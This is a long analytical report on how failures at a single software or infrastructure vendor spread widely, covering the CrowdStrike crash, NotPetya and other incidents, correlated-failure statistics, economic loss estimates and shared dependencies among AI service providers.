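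Microsoft said it had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock (Microsoft, 2024), and it released a tool that ran the repair from a USB stick. Microsoft's instructions described two methods. The first deleted the file directly and did not need an administrator's password, but often needed the BitLocker key. The second sometimes worked without the key but needed an administrator account on the computer. Either way, somebody had to insert the stick and restart the machine, and some organisations had blocked USB drives for security.

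Administrators could repair virtual computers in cloud data centres remotely. They could disconnect the virtual disk, attach it to a working machine, delete the faulty file and put the disk back, or restore the whole machine from a copy saved before 04:09. Meanwhile, criminals circulated a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software, and CrowdStrike warned customers to use only its official channels.

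On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced an automatic repair. Its cloud service began to identify the faulty file as harmful, so a computer stuck in the restart loop could recover on its own if its connection was good enough. By 23 July the company had turned this on for its main commercial services, but government customers on separate systems had to ask for it.

Meyers told the hearing that most of the recovery happened after an automatic repair became available. If so, the need to repair computers by hand explains the long first weekend better than it explains the recovery as a whole. He testified that the automatic repair came within "the next day or so", but in his written statement he dated it to 22 July, three days after the crash.

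By the evening of 24 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was almost back to normal after ten days. The percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use on 24 July was probably lower than 97%. They also measure only whether computers were running, and an organisation could still have a backlog of work.

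### Which checks would have stopped the crash

The most dependable safeguard would have been a bounds check, a few lines of code in the interpreter that compare the requested position with the length of the list before reading from it. With that check, the July rule would have failed to detect anything, but Windows would have kept running. CrowdStrike added it on 25 July and sent it to existing sensors in a later update.

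Several other checks could have caught this mistake before release. CrowdStrike's tools now compare the number of fields with the number of values when programmers build the sensor, and its tests put specific text in each field in turn. The simplest test would have been to load the finished channel file on a few ordinary Windows computers and wait for a program to open a named pipe. But all these checks depend on someone anticipating the problem or running the right test, while a bounds check protects the computer even when a bad rule gets past them all.

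A staged rollout, which CrowdStrike has since adopted for its rules, would have limited the damage, but the first group of computers would still have crashed. The company took 78 minutes to withdraw the file even with millions of machines failing, so the first stage would have had to last at least that long, and probably longer because fewer customers would have been raising the alarm.

Running the interpreter outside the kernel would also have limited the damage, because the fault would have crashed part of Falcon but not Windows. SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout* reports that Microsoft has since announced changes to Windows that let security products do more of their work outside the kernel. CrowdStrike objects that a security program that fails outside the kernel still leaves a gap in protection. That is true, but a short gap would have harmed most customers much less than a computer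 that would not start.

In 2007, a faulty update from the security firm Symantec also caused blue screens, Representative Eric Swalwell told the House hearing. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel, and built a mechanism that detected errors and returned the computer to a working state. Such a mechanism in Falcon would not have prevented the first crash, but it could have spared many customers a visit from a technician with a USB stick.

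## What makes a vendor's fault global

Vendors often release faulty updates, but most cause only minor trouble for a few customers. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike crash became global because four conditions held at once. Many important organisations used the software (reach). The software, or code delivered through it, could stop a whole computer (privilege). The harmful change arrived everywhere at nearly the same time (simultaneity), and customers could not quickly undo it (difficulty of recovery).

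Hacker and colleagues also list four features of systemic risk, but theirs describe the harm: its scale, whether it exceeds the sum of individual losses, whether it can be reversed, and how unpredictably it spreads. Scale and reversibility roughly match reach and recovery. Their list has no equivalent of privilege or simultaneity, though a vendor can reduce both without giving up customers.

### How NotPetya and CrowdStrike score

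Both events had wide reach because of who used the software, although most of the world's computers ran neither program. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, names the drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the building materials group Saint-Gobain among NotPetya's victims, alongside Maersk. CISA's *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports infections in finance, transport, energy, commercial facilities and healthcare.

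Falcon was designed to run in the kernel, which gave it high privileges. M.E.Doc needed no such privileges, but NotPetya gained additional ones by stealing passwords. Where it obtained administrator rights, it also encrypted the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts, according to CISA. A program with modest rights can therefore be as dangerous as a security product if an attacker can get an administrator's password from the computer it runs on.

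Both changes arrived within hours. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* shows that the backdoor contacted the update server every two minutes, so a computer that was switched on would receive a new command almost immediately. CrowdStrike's file reached millions of machines in 78 minutes. If the same 8.5 million computers had crashed evenly over a year, about 23,000 would have failed each day. Technicians could have kept up with repairs at that rate, and CrowdStrike would have withdrawn the file after the first few thousand crashes.

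On recovery NotPetya scores worse, because it made its victims' data unreadable, while the CrowdStrike crash left the data on the disk intact.

### Four more failures

In 2020, intruders hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the altered updates. According to the US government, the intruders went further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Customers installed the updates over several months and nothing broke, so the backdoor stayed hidden until December.

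Kaseya's customers were mostly small IT firms that used its VSA software to manage other companies' computers. In July 2021 a criminal gang exploited flaws in VSA servers that those firms ran themselves, and sent out ransomware disguised as an update. Kaseya counted about 60 direct victims, but up to 1,500 of their clients, most of which had never chosen Kaseya, lost access to their files.

In 2010 the security company McAfee had an accident closely resembling CrowdStrike's. On 21 April it released a file of virus definitions that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a program that runs many of Windows' background services, as a virus. Microsoft warned that computers would restart repeatedly once McAfee's software had quarantined the program. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) explains that companies using McAfee's central management tool received the bad file faster, but could not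 use it to repair the damage because the affected machines had lost their network connection.

Infopackets' *McAfee Update Crashes 'Hundreds of Thousands' XP PCs* also reports McAfee's own estimate that the fault affected less than 0.5% of its customers. Both numbers may be right, since a small percentage of a very large customer base is still a lot of computers. The fault mainly affected one version of Windows XP, which limited its reach. The update came at a worse time for American offices than CrowdStrike's did. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gives the release time as 6 a.m. on the US Pacific coast, or 9 a.m. in New York, when staff there were turning on their computers. McAfee blamed a change in its quality assurance environment, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

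Cloudflare, whose network stands between millions of websites and their visitors, had a different kind of accident on 18 November 2025. Its bot detector uses a file of traits to distinguish people from automated visitors. The company rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The detector normally used about 60 traits and could hold no more than 200, so the oversized file caused the software handling web traffic to fail, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

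| Event | Reach | Privilege | Simultaneity | Difficulty of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 (attack) | High | High, mostly through stolen passwords | High: about three hours | Very high: data unreadable, machines rebuilt |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | High | High: kernel | High: 78 minutes | High: mostly one machine at a time at first |
| SolarWinds, 2020 (attack) | High | High: network management | Low: months | High: intruders hard to find and remove |
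| Kaseya, 2021 (attack) | Medium | High: control of clients' computers | High: hours | High: encrypted files |
| McAfee, 2010 (accident) | Medium | High: could remove parts of Windows | High: hours | High: no network connection |
| Cloudflare, 2025 (accident) | Very high | Medium: websites' traffic, but not their computers | Very high: minutes | Low: one central repair |

Cloudflare's file spread faster than the others and affected a larger part of the internet, yet most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Engineers put an old version of the file into the distribution system and restarted the software. Unlike CrowdStrike and McAfee, they still controlled every failed machine. A fault that spreads quickly is less dangerous when the vendor can send a correction just as quickly.

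Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, when another change stopped traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) identifies the common element in both outages as the company's ability to change settings worldwide within seconds. The company already released new program code in stages but sent out settings all at once, as CrowdStrike had before July 2024.

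### Malice and accident use the same channel

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike file both arrived through ordinary update channels, so neither would have looked unusual to a customer watching its network. WeLiveSecurity's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) describes how the M.E.Doc backdoor hid stolen information in cookies, small pieces of data that programs routinely attach to web requests.

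The NotPetya attackers added a way to spread beyond M.E.Doc's update channel, to computers that had never run the software. They also made recovery harder. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-014* (2017) reports that NotPetya overwrote the first 25 sectors of the disk and saved a copy of only one of them. By contrast, a vendor that has made a mistake knows what it changed and wants to help, and CrowdStrike published repair instructions within hours.

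Attackers don't always want to do as much damage as possible. The SolarWinds intruders were spies and would have lost their access if they had broken anything. The gang behind the Kaseya attack wanted money, so it needed a way to restore the files it had encrypted. Kaseya obtained a master key about three weeks after the attack. NotPetya's makers wanted disruption and had no reason to make recovery possible.

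In the first hours it can be hard to tell an attack from an accident. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because only some database servers had received the permissions change, so each new file could be good or bad. The company's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence. The team stopped the bad files almost three hours after the first errors.

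### Why the average hides the danger

Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same software, and each has a 1% chance of losing it on any given day. On average, 10 will lose it each day, whether or not their failures are correlated. The correlation determines how widely the daily number varies around 10.

Let N be the number of users, p the chance that each one fails, and r the correlation between the failures of any two users. When r is 0, one user's failure has no bearing on another's. When r is 1, they always fail together. The variance of the number failing is

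Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each user contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and these contributions add up to the part before the square brackets. Each user is also paired with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds r times p(1 − p). The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results are from the average, is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation (r) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | A pattern that would produce it |
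|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | About 3 | Between 4 and 16 failures on most days |
| 0.1 | 10 | About 32 | About 9 failures on ordinary days, and all 1,000 on one day in 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | About 99 | No failures on 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 on the other |

If users' failures are uncorrelated (r = 0), the chance that more than 30 users fail on the same day is below one in ten million. With a correlation of just 0.1, all users could fail on the same day about once every three years.

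A customer who looks only at p sees no difference between the three rows, because its own software fails on about one day in 100 in all of them. A contract that promises 99% availability doesn't distinguish them either. But a hospital that is the only one to lose its computers can send patients to the next hospital and get a technician the same morning. If all 1,000 organisations fail together, the next hospital is also down and the technicians are busy.

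Having more users doesn't help either if their failures are correlated. With a million independent users, the standard deviation of the number that fail is about 99, or 0.01% of all users. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 31,500, or more than 3%, and adding users barely changes that share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar result for AI agents that share a foundation model. In the paper's model, part of the risk remains however many agents there are. Its numbers are illustrative, so the paper shows how such a risk would behave but not how large it is.

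The formula also treats p as fixed, which is reasonable for accidents but less so for attacks. Nagaraj and Lee model a bad update as a shock that comes at a random time, whereas an attacker chooses the time and the target. If breaking into a vendor takes the same effort however many customers it has, a vendor with more customers is a better target. Popularity can then increase both the chance of a failure and the number of users it affects at once.

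### The monoculture debate

In September 2003, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that dependence on a single operating system had become a danger to society. They cited figures that put Microsoft Windows at 94% of US consumer operating system sales. Someone writing a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could therefore expect the next machine to run Windows. The worms Nimda and Slammer had recently spread through Windows computers.

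The argument's most useful distinction is between redundancy and diversification. Redundancy means keeping spares, which protects against random faults but not against something that can disable them all, as with the nuclear plant's second pump. To protect against that, an organisation needs diversification, which means using systems that differ, just as a farmer who grows several crops will not lose everything to one blight.

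Geer and colleagues doubted that customers would diversify on their own, and wanted governments to intervene. Microsoft had tied its programs so closely to Windows, and so many people exchanged Office documents, that leaving was expensive. The trade association that published the report had already warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

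Bradner (2004) replied that diversification was impractical. He accepted that if an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code, an attack on one would threaten only about 10% of its machines. But he could find no more than three realistic choices for personal computers, and called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant".

Others argued that uniformity could make computers safer. The US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop machines, and a workshop of specialists met in 2007 to consider the risks. Its report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three types:

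- Configuration attacks exploit a badly set up computer. Uniformity helps, because experts can prepare one secure setup for everyone.
- Technology attacks exploit a mistake in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because every machine has the same mistake.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised computer and move to others that trust it. Diversity can make these worse, because the attacker needs only one weak system among many different ones to get in.

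The participants believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common, and they advised the Air Force to go ahead. To limit technology attacks, they recommended automated diversity, in which each computer arranges the same program differently in memory, so that an attack written for one arrangement usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture with this protection was a sensible defence.

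By 2010 Schneier, one of the original seven authors, had come to partly agree with this view. *Software Monoculture* pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Schneier also thought that running two systems offered little more protection than running one. It takes more expertise and money, and a company may end up with two poorly defended systems instead of one good one.

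### How the arguments fare against the six events

Maersk's experience supports the distinction between redundancy and diversification. Its spare copies of Active Directory shared one weakness, while its Linux computers and mainframes were different and survived. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay recalled that a few Linux and Mac machines kept his workplace going when a McAfee update disabled its Windows computers.

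But the 2003 report focused mainly on the wrong monoculture, the shared operating system. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike crash both depended on Windows, yet the crash in July 2024 left more than 99% of Windows machines unharmed. The computers that failed also shared a vendor that could change them remotely. A government that tracked only operating systems' market share would probably have overlooked M.E.Doc, SolarWinds and Kaseya.

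Differences between customers' computers slowed the Storm worm, which had to get past each computer's defences. They offer much less protection when the harm comes from a vendor, because the vendor designs its updates to work on all of its customers' computers. Once the Falcon file arrived on a Windows machine, the customer's firewall and network settings made no difference.

Cloudflare had some diversity in its traffic software when the oversized file went out, because it was moving customers from an old version to a new one. Both versions received the file and failed at the same time, but in different ways. Customers on the new version got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people.

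The advice to rely on one system and defend it well is harder to accept after these events, because Falcon, McAfee's antivirus program and Cloudflare's bot detector were all part of the defence. Automated diversity would not have helped much either. It can stop attacks that exploit memory errors, but NotPetya spread mostly by logging in with valid passwords, and the SolarWinds backdoor arrived inside a program that customers had chosen to run. The workshop also acknowledged that its method turns break-ins into outages, which does little to help an organisation that cannot tolerate an outage.

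Still, six famous failures are good evidence of how bad the worst days can be, but they cannot settle whether uniform systems are worse overall. They are famous because they were large, and nobody writes a report about the thousands of small break-ins that one carefully managed setup may prevent. They also don't test the workshop's strongest argument, which concerned badly configured computers, because none of the six began with a customer's configuration mistake.

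Suppose the 1,000 users are split equally between two vendors that share no components, and each vendor fails on one day in 100, taking all its customers down. By the variance formula, the standard deviation of the number of users down each day is 70, compared with 99 for a single vendor. With ten vendors it falls to about 31, because only about one pair of users in ten now shares a vendor. The average remains 10 users a day. Schneier is right that a second vendor reduces the spread only modestly, but it reduces the chance that everyone fails on the same day from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

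Using more vendors makes partial failures more frequent. With ten vendors, at least one fails on nearly 10% of days. A country that needs some of its hospitals working at all times is still better off with ten, but a company that connects all ten systems to one trusted network is not, because an intruder who breaks into any of them may reach the rest.

A company can therefore have good reasons to run one system in all its offices, provided other companies choose different ones. But if each company compares vendors by how often they fail, many will choose the vendor with the best record. Each company then lowers its own p, but together they raise r, which does not appear in any vendor's record.

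## How the damage reached people who did not use the software

Many of the people who suffered from NotPetya or the CrowdStrike crash had never chosen the software involved. They were waiting for a delivery, a flight or a test result from an organisation that could no longer use its computers.

### How a dead computer becomes someone else's loss

A company whose computers fail can often still do physical work, such as operating cranes or flying aircraft, but it loses the information about which container, passenger or patient comes next. Work piles up, and the people who depend on the company have to wait, find a substitute or go without.

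*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, gives several examples of how NotPetya harmed customers of the companies it hit. The drug maker Merck could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Customers of TNT Express, FedEx's European delivery business, still faced delays six weeks after the attack. The failure of Nuance's online service for transcribing doctors' dictation disrupted record-keeping in hospitals whose own computers still worked.

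Stopped payments spread in a similar way, since a bank that doesn't receive the money it expects may have too little to make its own payments. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) studied an attack that took a technology supplier to banks offline for several days. Banks with no direct exposure to the attack also ran short of funds and had to borrow or use their reserves.

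A closed airport check-in desk first delays the passengers waiting at it. If the airline then cancels their flight, the aircraft and crew don't reach the city where their next flight starts, and passengers there may be stranded even though every computer in that airport works.

Hospitals may have to cancel care when they lose access to records about patients or equipment. On the day of the CrowdStrike crash, the hospital group Mass General Brigham cancelled all non-urgent visits because staff could not open patients' records or the schedule, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review, describes a ransomware attack on a hospital in Dax, France, that disabled the system for tracking sterilised instruments. Staff could not verify that the instruments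 were safe, so the hospital cancelled operations.

### Tracing NotPetya through supply chains

To measure such losses, Crosignani and colleagues first identified companies that NotPetya had infected. They searched filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for words such as "NotPetya" and checked more than 4,500 newspaper articles by hand. They left out companies in Ukraine and Russia, and organisations that were not publicly traded, because other databases had too little information about them. This left eight large companies.

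| Company | Business | Reported loss | Loss as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $670 million | 0.7% |
| FedEx | Deliveries | $400 million | 1.2% |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million | 0.4% |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million | 0.3% |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million | 0.5% |
| Nuance | Dictation software | $92 million | 1.6% |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million | 0.6% |
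| WPP | Advertising | $15 million | 0.04% |

A commercial database of almost a million business relationships listed 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these eight companies. A second database provided annual accounts for 2014 to 2018.

The study compared each customer with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that had no link to the eight victims. In a stricter test, the comparison companies also had a supplier in the same industry as the victim. For instance, this test might compare a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk to a similar one that shipped with Evergreen, a carrier that NotPetya did not hit. Neither maker is likely to have chosen its carrier for the security of the carrier's Ukrainian office, so a difference that appeared between the two makers after June 2017 probably came from the attack.

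The measure of profit was earnings before interest and taxes, divided by the company's total assets. The study then calculated

effect = (change in customers' profit rate) − (change in comparison companies' profit rate)

The study's main result is an effect of −1.3 percentage points on customers' profit rate, which equals about a quarter of the median company's profit rate. As a hypothetical example, if customers' rate fell from 6% to 5% while the comparison companies' rose from 6% to 6.3%, the effect would be −1 − 0.3, or −1.3 points.

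Customers with few alternatives bore almost all the losses. Those with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Customers also lost more if the victim spent heavily on research relative to its sales, which was used in the study as a sign that its products were hard to replace.

The victims' suppliers had no significant losses, probably because they could still deliver their goods or sell them to someone else. The study also found no effect on the customers of the victims' customers.

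One reason may be that the customers could draw on savings and borrow. They spent some of their cash and other liquid assets, and their long-term debt rose by about one percentage point as a share of total assets. Confidential US bank data on 85 of the customers show that they drew more on credit lines, which are loans a bank has already agreed to provide when needed. The banks considered these customers riskier and charged them higher interest, but the customers repaid as reliably as other companies and did not cut jobs or investment.

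That protection depended on the banks still working. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary by the same researchers, warns that the outcome could have been worse if NotPetya had also hit the banks.

Customers also changed suppliers. Within six months they had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with suppliers in the affected supplier's industry than the comparison companies had, and in 2018 they became more likely to drop the affected supplier. Adding suppliers first makes sense for a company that wants to keep producing while it switches. The new suppliers had stronger cybersecurity, according to the published article (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2022).

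### Did customers lose four times as much as the victims?

The study's best-known claim is that the direct victims' customers lost about four times as much as the victims themselves. The dollar estimates fell with each revision. The first version, from July 2020, put the customers' loss at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*). In October 2020, Crosignani and colleagues estimated $10 billion, against $2.2 billion for the victims. The July 2021 revision gives $7.3 billion against $1.8 billion. By then the researchers had changed their measure of profit, removed financial companies and enlarged the comparison group. The published article's summary keeps the fourfold ratio.

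The 2021 figure of $7.3 billion also depends on a doubtful calculation. The study's averages imply that the customers together had about $9.1 trillion in assets and made about $560 billion a year in profit. The estimate is 1.3% of that profit, but the study measured a fall in profit equal to 1.3% of assets, which would be about $118 billion a year. Crosignani and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but they seem to have applied the percentage to profit instead of assets. The same method comes close to reproducing the October 2020 figure.

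A loss of $118 billion isn't believable either. The statistical analysis weights all customers equally, whatever their size, so the average effect may come largely from small companies, whose profits vary widely. Multiplying that average by the assets of the largest companies would then greatly exaggerate the loss. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points.

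Michael Gofman, an economist at the University of Rochester, raised other objections to the October 2020 version in his discussion slides, *Pirates without Borders* (Gofman 2020). He pointed out that the disruption lasted weeks while the study measured profits over two years, in which other things could have gone wrong. He also wanted closer matches between customers and comparison companies. The 2021 revision partly addressed this second objection by using a stricter comparison group, and the result held. The revision still measured profits over two years.

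Gofman also gave reasons why the true damage might be higher. Maersk reimbursed many customers for their expenses, so those customers' accounts may not show the full cost of the attack to them. And the study left out most victims in Ukraine, including hospitals, banks and power companies.

There is fairly good evidence that customers lost money, and that those with few alternative suppliers lost more. Unlike the fourfold ratio, this evidence doesn't depend on the dollar conversion. The ratio should not be used to predict the indirect cost of another failure.

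### Where the $10 billion total comes from

The $10 billion usually quoted as NotPetya's total cost comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* calls it the official US government estimate. Later works, including the New York Fed researchers' own summary, repeat the number without showing how it was reached. The October 2020 estimate of customers' losses is a separate figure that happens to match.

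Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, tried to trace the money in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. He found about $4.9 billion:

- up to $560 million in Ukraine
- $1.7 billion at Merck
- $1 billion at FedEx
- $300 million at Maersk
- $1.3 billion at Saint-Gobain, Mondelez and other companies

Even this half is uncertain. Johansmeyer's amounts for Merck and FedEx are more than twice what the New York Fed study took from company filings and news reports, partly because the Merck amount comes from insurance data. With the lower amounts, the total falls to about $3.2 billion. The Ukrainian figure appears to come from an estimate of 0.5% of the country's annual output, which The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces to the "boldest" of several assumptions.

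Johansmeyer adds perhaps $245 million for Russia, using a percentage he admits is arbitrary. He also assumes that companies which reported no loss lost little, since large listed companies would normally have to disclose serious damage. If that is right, the other $5 billion is hard to explain. Small companies and indirect losses could account for some of it, but nobody has published a breakdown. The total is best treated as a rough official guess.

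### What internet scans found at American hospitals

No public body monitors whether hospitals' computer systems are working. But researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had built a system to detect ransomware attacks on hospitals from the outside, and it was running when CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used it to study 2,232 US hospitals whose organisations keep their records in Epic, a widely used system.

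Every three hours the system contacted the hospitals' public internet addresses and flagged any hospital where the number of replies differed sharply from the previous two weeks. Every two and a half hours it contacted the interfaces through which other software requests patient records. On 19 July it found disruption at 759 of the hospitals, or 34.0%. The address scans alone found 460 of these, the record interface checks alone found 206, and both methods found the other 93.

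Four researchers then tried to work out what each of 1,098 failed services did, mostly by visiting its web page or reading the page's code. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and looking up test results. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff schedules, and 58 supported research. The remaining 631 were either irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

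Most of the disruption was short. Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, 321 appear to have recovered within six hours, while 43 took more than 48 hours. (The paper calls these both "services" and "hospitals", but its percentages match only the number of hospitals.) The record interfaces were down for a median of about five hours.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" and objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows and Falcon, or whether they had really been down (Fierce Healthcare, *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, 2025).

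This is a fair objection to blaming CrowdStrike for any particular failure, but it's less convincing against the overall pattern. The record interfaces had 128 failures that day, compared with an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Tully and colleagues give no similar daily comparison for the address scans, which found most of the 759 hospitals, so some of those hospitals may have had unrelated problems. Checking whether each hospital ran Falcon would not settle the question, because a hospital without it could still lose a service that an outside supplier ran on computers that had it.

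The study measured only whether computers answered requests from outside, not deaths, delayed treatments or mistakes, so it cannot show whether patients came to harm. A server that did not answer might have left a ward without test results, or the ward might have had another way to see them. The scans also missed many systems behind firewalls or in the cloud, so a hospital could have had serious problems that the researchers did not see. Because every hospital in the sample used Epic, 34% is not an estimate for all US hospitals.

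### Why Delta took longer to recover

Windows computers at Delta, United and American Airlines crashed on the same Friday morning. By Monday, United and American were flying close to their normal schedules, but Delta was still cancelling hundreds of flights. Delta told investors in August 2024 that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Delta's main difficulty was the software that tracks its crews. An airline has to know where each pilot and flight attendant is and how many more hours they may legally work. The first cancellations left crews scattered across the country, and Delta said one of its tracking tools could not process so many changes. Even after repairing its computers, the airline had to cancel more flights until it could match crews to aircraft, and those cancellations left more crew members in the wrong places.

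Delta also said that about half its systems ran on Windows and that its staff had to repair each affected machine by hand. Microsoft's lawyers replied that Delta had not modernised its technology as its competitors had, and Delta answered that it had invested billions of dollars. Both companies were preparing for a legal dispute, so neither account is impartial. But they agree that Delta's crew system was slow to recover. This slow recovery explains the difference between Delta and its competitors better than the number of crashed computers does.

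Delta put the cost at about $500 million: $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. This figure helps check Parametrix's estimate that the crash cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix published its estimate five days after the crash, when few companies had reported their losses, so it relied on a model of which companies were affected and what the interruption would cost them. It estimated that the Fortune 500 airlines lost about $860 million in total. Delta's loss alone was well over half of that, so either the estimate for airlines was too low or Delta's case was exceptional.

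Parametrix put the loss for health care companies at $1.94 billion, which is probably the source of the figure of nearly $2 billion that Digital Health Insights gives without attribution. Parametrix's overall total of $5.4 billion leaves out smaller companies, most foreign ones and public hospitals. It also covers only direct losses, not those of passengers, patients and business customers. Comparing it with NotPetya's $10 billion is therefore weak evidence of which event did more damage.

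### What made some victims lose more than others

The vendor's failure determined which computers stopped, but how the victims had set up their systems and businesses explains much of the difference in cost. As a share of assets, Nuance lost more than 40 times as much as WPP. WPP had not fully integrated its systems, which limited the damage from NotPetya, while Nuance's product was an online service.

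Preparation also helped, but only if it covered the kind of failure that happened. Crosignani and colleagues report that the law firm DLA Piper had planned for losing a data centre or an important online service, but not for losing everything at once. After two weeks it decided to erase its systems and start again. Kotidis and Schreft found that continuity plans more than halved the effect on payments of the attack on the banks' technology supplier, which is stronger evidence than any one company's story. Mass General Brigham's managers have also concentrated on what staff do when the computers are down, including how they record care on paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

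The most important protection for people who depended on the affected companies was being able to go elsewhere. A manufacturer that could not ship with Maersk in June 2017 could try Evergreen, and the New York Fed study suggests that customers with several such choices lost little. But the study covered an attack that left most of the victims' competitors working. A passenger whose Delta flight was cancelled on the first morning of the July 2024 outage would have found United and American cancelling flights too.

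## When many users lose the same AI provider

The same faulty file crashed computers at Delta, United and American, so stranded passengers could learn why all three airlines were in trouble. The cause was less clear to users of AI models on the morning of 3 September 2026, when three of the best-known services, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, failed within an hour and a half of one another. Their makers gave different explanations or almost none. In June, customers of Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, had lost access to its two newest models for 19 days because of a government order.

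### The layers beneath an AI service

A request to an AI model passes through equipment and software from several companies, any of which may also serve the provider's competitors. The customer usually sees the same error message no matter which part fails.

| Layer | What it does | A failure or decision at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Carries requests to the provider and filters out hostile traffic | Cloudflare's oversized file, November 2025 |
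| Cloud | Rents out computers, storage and databases | Amazon Web Services, October 2025 |
| Data centre | Houses and powers the chips | SpaceX's site in Memphis, September 2026 |
| Provider | Checks logins and sends each request to a suitable computer | OpenAI's routing error, September 2026 |
| Model | Produces the answer | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

The top layers have many users. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies for investors, counted more than 1,000 customers that each pay Anthropic over $1 million a year. But a customer choosing a fallback needs to know whether the two services depend on the same component, which it can't learn from customer counts or market shares.

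The cloud failure of October 2025 shows how hard it can be to find out which services depend on the same infrastructure. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) traces the failure to a defect in the system that gives a database service its internet address in one Amazon region. Other Amazon services needed that database, and the problems lasted more than 14 hours. They disrupted ChatGPT, the messaging app Snapchat and the office tool Slack, whose users had no reason to think the three were connected.

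In June 2025 a failure at Google Cloud also disabled several Cloudflare services, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers. These services failed because Cloudflare kept some of its data in storage that went down with Google's systems. Anyone using Cloudflare as a backup for Google would have temporarily lost both.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a similar problem on 23 July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), maintenance went wrong on an infrastructure provider's network and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second round of failures that lasted until the afternoon. OpenAI's customers had no contract with that provider and no way to influence its maintenance.

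### Rivals in the same data centre

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports this capacity as more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns the data centre. It also owns xAI, which makes Grok and competes directly with Anthropic.

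Anthropic made the deal because it was short of computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter. A provider that short of capacity has little choice of supplier, because few companies have 220,000 spare chips.

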